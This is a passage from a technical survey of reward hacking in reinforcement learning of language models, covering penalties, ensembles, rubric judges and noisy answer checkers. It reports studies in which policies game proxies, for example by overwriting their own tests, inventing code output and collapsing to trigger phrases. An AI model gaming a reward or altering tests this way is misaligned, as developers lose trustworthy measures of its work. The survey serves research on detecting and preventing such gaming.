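| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
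| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimisation did serious harm in every setting. The chi-squared penalty prevented that harm. It achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic response. For the chatbot, where a whole answer counts as one action, its advantage over the KL penalty was 0.13, less than the spread between KL runs. The results with penalties are best cases, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty.

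### A cautious form of best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, n. Raising it makes it more likely that at least one answer is good, but also that one has a badly inflated score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that separates these effects. It draws n answers, computes a threshold from their scores, then goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The top-scoring answer is the most likely to be selected, but its selection isn't guaranteed. The method requires no training and approximates the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce.

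Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty strength, average true reward never falls below a certain limit, however large n becomes. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee, and it can perform arbitrarily worse with a large enough n than with a carefully chosen n.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies on the proxy's scores will fall short of a policy that always gives good answers, however many answers it samples. The minimum shortfall is proportional to the proxy's typical error on the starting model's answers, and inversely proportional to the square root of how often that model gives a good answer. If the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.1 when one answer in 16 is good, and at least 0.25 when one in 100 is good.

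Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the cautious method on school mathematics problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 draws per problem. With the weakest reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 4.1% and the cautious method raised it by 5.6%. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12–13%, and best-of-n was slightly ahead.

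The cautious method therefore prevented a loss when the proxy was poor and made no difference when it was good. Replacing the weakest reward model with the largest improved best-of-n by nearly 19 points, about three times the gain from caution. The comparison also slightly favours the cautious method, because the researchers tuned its penalty strength but not n.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

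An ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples. The developer can average their scores, which cancels independent errors, or use the lowest score, so that an output needs a high score from every model to win. In the three-output example, suppose four reward models give C its inflated score of 0.64 and a fifth gives it its true value of 0.4. The lowest-score rule assigns C a score of 0.4, so C can no longer win.

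The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With five members, this is 0.2 if the errors are independent, 0.6 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.92 if ρ is 0.9. Adding members never brings it below ρ. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained model are unlikely to have a low ρ.

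In early work, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Reviewing this work in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining hacking to systematic errors that the ensemble members share. Similarly, for image generators, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2026 study in which policies could exploit rewards for beauty and for consistency separately, and combining the rewards only partly solved the problem.

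### Combining rewards for different qualities

Developers also combine rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing. The way these rewards are combined can cause a failure that neither reward causes alone. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

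| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Problems solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The collapse occurs because the reward is the average of correctness and brevity. A bare guess is certain to earn 0.5 for being short, whereas a long worked solution that is right 60% of the time earns 0.3 on average. Training therefore favours guessing, even though a short correct solution would earn 1.

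Giving brevity a small weight does not reliably help, because the training algorithm scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the algorithm's rescaling makes even a tiny brevity bonus as strong a training signal as a large one. Taking the lower of the correctness and brevity rewards also fails, because long correct solutions then earn nothing and the policy cannot progress from long solutions to short correct ones.

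Li and colleagues' remedy rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, and still gives some reward to long correct answers. It cut the average length by 44% and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. To decide which reward should control the others, they train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that shortcuts require large changes in behaviour. This method chose correctness every time, but they note that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. Because their correctness reward was an exact check against known answers, the experiment shows how to protect a good reward from a distracting one but does not address how to repair a bad reward.

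### Larger policies can find new exploits

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found evidence that flawed rewards become more dangerous as capability increases. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, which were traffic, pandemic response, glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the policy network grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

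In the traffic task, true reward can fall suddenly because larger policies adopt a different strategy. Small policies merged onto the motorway normally, and only larger ones raised average speed by blocking the on-ramp. The smaller policies' results were little help in predicting this change. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy, but each detector they reported did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have been enough either, since it usually remained positive.

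Two of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In pandemic response, larger policies imposed restrictions early and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward penalised the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. In glucose control, larger policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so they scored worse on a true reward based on the patient's expected costs. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles in a glucose-control environment, making health the true reward and the cost of insulin part of the proxy. The traffic results are therefore more convincing.

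### Larger language models and the quality of the reward

Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend in models that process both images and text. They trained Qwen3-VL policies with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added keywords describing the image. A much larger model judged what share of each policy's outputs showed reward hacking.

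| Policy size | Form and refusal | Plus answer keywords | Plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under every reward. But training with the crudest reward lowered average quality at every size, and 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. The reward that used answer keywords raised average quality at every size, but 26.4% of the largest policy's answers still got worse.

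Adding image keywords increased hacking at every size, because a policy can mention objects without having used the image. On a separate task about charts, the researchers used a model to judge the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a check's reliability matters more than its coverage. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in task as well as checker. The chart judge was also the model that measured hacking in the main experiments, so its systematic errors could have affected both training and evaluation.

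These results need not conflict with those of Pan and colleagues. Any policy can refuse a question, so finding that shortcut takes no extra capability, and extra capability may instead help the policy answer properly. In the traffic task, the exploit was harder to find than the intended behaviour. If this explanation is right, increasing a policy's size does harm when it lets the policy find a new exploit and helps when it makes the intended task easier.

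Using a larger model sometimes does little to compensate for a flawed reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games that have a visible reward and a hidden true one. In a boat race, models learned to step back and forth over one arrow to collect its reward. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 and the hidden one stayed near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50. In another game, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on both rewards, but the gap between the two rewards stayed at about 15 points.

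The models had settled on the shortcut before trying a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao tried an entropy bonus, a form of regularisation that rewards varied outputs. A small bonus had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the models incoherent. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploits.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resisted exploitation better in their controlled family of proxies, but size and resistance are less closely related among publicly available reward models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers to the same question. The professional-domain pairs covered law, policy and compliance. In each of these pairs, one answer was good and the other had a similar length and structure but contained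 a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat.

The reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall. The largest scored 79.9%, below one with 8 billion parameters (84.1%) and one with 3 billion (82.8%). It did score higher than the 1.8-billion-parameter model in its own family (70.0%). Differences in training data and method probably explain much of the remaining variation. The overall scores also obscure severe weaknesses. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer had its caveats removed.

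Liu and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model's last step multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights. The researchers take pairs that the model gets wrong, find how the features of the good and flawed answers typically differ, and remove the part of the weights that responds to that difference. For the largest model, this raised accuracy on the targeted flaws from 73% to 88%, while accuracy on other flaws fell from 83% to 81%. After the repair, the eight models still got between 8% and 21% of the targeted pairs wrong. The test used a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show whether training a policy against the repaired model would expose other weaknesses.

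### Stronger judges make fewer mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as judges for tasks without a simple right answer, and often give the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two ways this can fail. A judge may credit an answer for a criterion the answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

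The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
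|---|---|---|
| weak, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| strong, medicine | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| strong, science | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

These shares are conservative, because one panel member's approval was enough to count a credit as valid. Optimisation magnified the difference between the judges. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge gave wrongful credit about twice as often as the strong one in medicine and nearly four times as often in science. During training, the weak judge's runs produced about seven times as many wrongful credits as the strong judge's. Testing the judges only on the untrained policy's answers would therefore have understated the value of the strong one.

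The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that were not in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, scores for the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Scores for the policy trained with the strong judge were still rising at the end.

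### Incomplete rubrics

Training with the strong judge improved results on HealthBench but may not have made the answers better overall. The panel compared the medical policy's answers from before and after this training. Using the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is far easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. HealthBench also uses rubrics, with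 76.1% of their weight on content that should be present, which may be why scores on it improved.

A stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a perfect judge could not penalise faults not covered by the rubric. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser sacrifices whatever the objective omits.

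The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. The researchers validated the panel against human experts on individual criteria, not on overall preferences, so its judgments without a rubric may reflect biases, perhaps towards shorter answers. They also trained each configuration only once. However, all three panel members agreed on the direction of the split between completeness and the other qualities.

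### Adding information or limiting the search

A penalty or a cautious selection rule doesn't change how outputs rank under the proxy. In the three-output example, it can keep the policy from producing C often, but C still has a higher proxy score than A. It helps only by limiting how far the policy optimises the proxy.

The training schedule can also delay exploitation of a flaw without removing it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied policies learning to solve coding problems in environments with a known loophole, which stayed open throughout training. From a few small training runs, they predicted when a policy would start exploiting the loophole in at least half of its attempts. By choosing a better order for the same problems, they postponed this point by 97%, which nearly doubled the useful training time. Exploitation began earlier when training moved from easy problems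 to hard ones, or when the policy made more attempts per problem.

Setting the right limit usually requires information about the true reward, but the rubric study offers a partial substitute. The policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore stop at about the right time without using a panel. But the measure tracks how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it cannot detect problems that the rubric omits.

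Better judges, reference answers and labelled examples of flawed answers can change which output the proxy ranks highest. They can therefore raise the limit on what optimisation achieves if the new information is reliable, which the image keywords were not. Ensembles add no new judgments, but disagreement among their members can reveal where the existing data are uninformative. A larger policy may bring relevant knowledge from pretraining, but it does not correct the reward. For the medical rubrics, asking judges to set the rubric aside provided the missing information, and a developer can run this check on a small sample of answers during training.

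## Experiments that put errors into the answer checker

In RLVR, an answer checker supplies the reward, but answer keys contain mistakes and tests miss bugs. Many researchers assumed that RLVR would be hard to game, since checking an answer takes less judgement than applying a rubric. Papers since 2025 have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much the checker's errors matter. Mathematics and programming suit experiments on this question because researchers can take a nearly perfect checker, add errors of a chosen kind, and keep the original to measure the true reward.

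### How RLVR scores an answer

Developers often use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy attempts each question several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a policy attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, and one of its six wrong attempts gives the answer X.

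| Checker | Each right answer | Wrong answer X | Each other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| flips every reward for this question | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| answer key wrongly lists X | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| answer key lists a number that no attempt gave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the rewards reverses the update exactly. A misprinted answer key rewards one particular wrong answer, and if no attempt gives that answer, the question has no effect on training. Papers on "noisy rewards" may study any of these errors, which explains much of their disagreement.

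### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that one model improved greatly even when its rewards were meaningless. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 when incorrect labels were rewarded, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 when only the format of the answer was rewarded.

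Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the policy cannot have learned this from them. Model families other than Qwen, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit on how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one round of updates. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 gets no further push once it passes 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit its limit, which is impossible. Clipping therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common, and can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. For example, Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems in code without running it, and the share of answers that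 did so rose from 65% to over 90% under meaningless rewards.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a test from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

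*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It proposes that model strength matters instead. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training does less damage and is more likely to end in a gain. This would also explain the gains that the paper found in models outside the Qwen family.

Part of the improvement may reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template substantially lowers the untrained Qwen models' scores, and that the reported starting accuracy is probably too low. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting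 scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with officially released scores to expose discrepancies.

### Testing the explanations

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the model saved at many points in its training). They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. For a checkpoint from shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected text, random rewards raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 40.3%, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

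They then took two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Both checkpoints had seen the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, so the number of mistakes cannot explain the difference in their gains.

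In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%, but accuracy never rose above 23% without the instruction. They conclude that the prompt can bring out abilities that the model has but does not use reliably, and that random updates sometimes strengthen these abilities. A similar pattern appeared when they fine-tuned the checkpoints on examples with the numbers masked, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a feature specific to GRPO, such as clipping.

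These gains were too erratic for a developer to rely on. Only four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached high accuracy, and a developer would need correct answers to identify them. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

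Random rewards contain nothing to learn, so when a model improves under them, the improvement comes from pretraining and doesn't show that the model overcame bad rewards. The same effect makes any other flawed reward look better than it is when tested on that model. This is a serious problem for the literature because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

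### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

The best-known evidence that RLVR tolerates wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, and flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions. PPO is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the rewards for a group of answers.

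The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its score peaked at 75.9% with correct rewards and at 72.0% with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. With rewards flipped for 50% of questions, they carried no information and training failed. Random rewards therefore did not help this model under PPO, although they had helped the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B under GRPO.

Lv and colleagues suspected that an attempt with a wrong answer can still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they ignored the answers and gave each attempt 0.025 points for every one of 40 common reasoning phrases it contained. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model overoptimised this proxy and kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

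The phrase experiment also makes the tolerance look less impressive. Training with a reward given without checking answers reached 70.2%, so checking them added only 5.7 points at the peak. Flipping the reward on 40% of the questions lost 3.8 points, about two thirds of that gain. Since most of the improvement on MATH-500 doesn't depend on correct rewards, the benchmark can show only a little of the harm from bad ones.

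Tolerance of errors also varies with the model and the pattern of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped. They also report that Plesner and colleagues could flip up to 15% of whole groups and keep the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0–4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing that flipping individual attempts would only slow training.

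Errors in the reward did more harm on open-ended tasks. Lv and colleagues trained policies on requests for help using reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies. The policy trained with the 85% model won 4% more often than it lost against the policy trained with the 75% model, and 25% more often than it lost against the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model also gave most answers similar scores, which may have weakened the training signal further.

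### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang examined the wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used, which were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced and a checker had marked wrong. They inspected 20 by hand and found that eight were actually right. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, and in others the checker had failed to match a right answer written in a different format.

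They cleaned the full dataset by having GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched any of those answers. They removed the matching labels, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. A final manual check of 100 examples found no errors by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

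The 8–10% loss mentioned earlier comes from training on these wrong labels. Scores fell by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems, which come from another competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm, but no share was harmless. On average, scores fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%.

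The policy could easily match the wrong labels because they were its own typical mistakes. It earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct labels, its answers became less varied, and its solutions to AIME problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought training on wrong labels was going better.

Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as labels, and the model ended up 6.7–27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The drop is surprising, since a policy should rarely match such a label. GRPO's rescaling may be responsible, because a single match among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.9, so training strongly reinforces the lucky guess.

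Changing the training algorithm did not help much. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO that correct biases in the update, skip groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, or change the clipping. All five finished 3.1–7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels, and none beat ordinary GRPO with the same wrong labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark. One variant corrects rewards for known error rates, much like the correction by Natarajan and colleagues, but it failed even when given the true rate.

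Mistakes made by people cause the same problem. BIRD is a widely used dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training questions, found errors in 372 (62%), and corrected them, with a second person verifying each correction. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected questions. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on corrected questions were 5.7–12.1% more accurate. Size alone did not make up for the errors, even though the largest model is far bigger than those in most such experiments.

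### Slower learning, drift or collapse

A theory by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predicts what random errors do under GRPO. It uses J, the checker's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, p changes at the rate

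dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, or zero when p is 0 or 1. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they vanish. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues observed the same change of direction at J = 0 when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs.

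The theory predicts that random errors affect only the speed of learning, as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. Under this theory, additional computation fully makes up for the checker's mistakes, which is the strongest version of the optimistic position.

In practice the delay can be much longer. According to the same equations, the error after training time t eventually shrinks as 1/t² with a perfect checker, but only as 1/t if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times. A developer with a fixed budget will usually stop well before the two runs reach similar errors.

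The type of error also matters, even when J is the same. Suppose 85% of attempts are wrong. A checker that rejects 70% of right answers and makes no other mistakes has a J of 0.3, as does one whose only mistake is to accept 70% of wrong answers, but by the formula, a model learns about twice as fast with the first checker. Experiments have also found that wrongful acceptances do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a perfect checker.

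Regularisation can turn the delay into a permanent loss of accuracy. Under the rule from the three-output example, with a KL penalty of β = 0.3, perfect rewards raise the accuracy of a policy that starts out right half the time to 97%. If random errors reduce J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, from 1 to 0.2, accuracy settles at 66% however long training lasts. Reducing β to 0.06 would restore the 97%, but a weaker penalty also gives the policy more freedom to exploit any systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed training length in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

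J does not explain why Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped. J is 0.4 at that level, so the model should have learned slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning. The theory also describes an average over unlimited samples, whereas real training uses a few attempts per question, and random variation between them might overwhelm a weak signal.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

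Lv and colleagues' flipped rewards differ in structure from Zhu and Kang's wrong labels. When rewards are flipped for 40% of questions, 60% of updates push the policy towards right answers and 40% push it away. The net effect across questions is positive (J = 0.2), and the policy learns the general skill that most updates reinforce.

With wrong labels, J differs from question to question, which is why correcting for a single error rate failed. Suppose the key lists a wrong answer to a question, and the policy gives that answer 15% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. The checker then accepts none of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so J is −0.25. Training pushes the policy towards that mistake, but the mistake is specific to the question, so the policy learns little that it can apply to other questions. This may be why accuracy on new problems didn't collapse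 even when every label was wrong.

The measured losses are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, while Zhu and Kang's variants lost at least 3.1 points with 50% wrong labels. The remaining disagreement is over whether to judge training with errors by how much it improves a model or by whether it matches training on clean data.

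### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built faulty checkers that, unlike the two kinds of error above, give the policy a trick that works on every question. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, a task for which an exact checker is available, and gave each faulty checker one simple flaw. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

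| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
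| accepts anything containing a programming language's name | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors in the checker did modest damage, except that OLMo lost 13.5 points. A checker that rejected a common format did almost no damage, because the models learned to use another one. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

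The two trigger words had very different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The polite word usually preceded a normal solution, so training reinforced both. But once nearly every attempt contained the word, all attempts earned the same reward and learning stopped. The programming language's name came with attempts to solve the problem in code. The model couldn't run the code, so it made up the output.

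Similarly, in Shao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math more often wrote code without running it as its scores rose. A flawed reward can reinforce much the same habit in two models but help one and ruin the other, because the effect depends on whether the habit is associated with correct answers for that model and task.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse if they were common, but usually faded before doing harm if they were rare. Two phrases had almost the same negative association with correct answers, but accuracy ended at about 2% for the one that appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and about 89% for the one that appeared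 in 5.9%. Phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare.

A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. A checker that accepts near misses on only one side of the right value accepts half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided checker does. But the one-sided checkers gave worse results, apparently because they taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

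The harm also depends on how reliably the flaw gives a reward. When the programming language's name earned a wrongful reward only 80% of the time, training slowed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw, and training was almost as good as with the exact checker. A plausible reason is that right answers always earned the reward, so solving the problem became the better strategy once the model could do it more than half the time. If so, an independent second check that catches exploits only half the time could be enough to prevent a collapse, at least on tasks that the model can learn to do honestly.

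Using the exact checker at one step in ten also largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The larger OLMo3-32B showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller models. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never produced the programming language's name during training, so that flaw did not harm it.

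### Flaws that researchers did not design

Studies collected by Gupta and Joshi found similar behaviour in real checkers. In one, the checker was a language model susceptible to certain stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into one of them. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted. Fine-tuning that checker on known exploits prevented such collapses, but a new search still found exploits that fooled it 9–31% of the time.

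Incomplete program tests did less harm. In a study of short Python problems, tests that missed some bugs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of solutions wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps, which suggests that the policy never found a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests. In another study, mathematics checkers rejected some correct answers, and fixing this error raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

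### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A policy has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, and fine-tuning data can help it do so. *Countdown-Code*, a March 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, gives models programming tasks in which they can overwrite the tests that score them. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama 3.1 8B, cheated little or not at all.

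Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their true reward levelled off instead of collapsing. The bad examples therefore seem to have affected how severely models cheated more than how many did, although there were too few models to establish either effect firmly.

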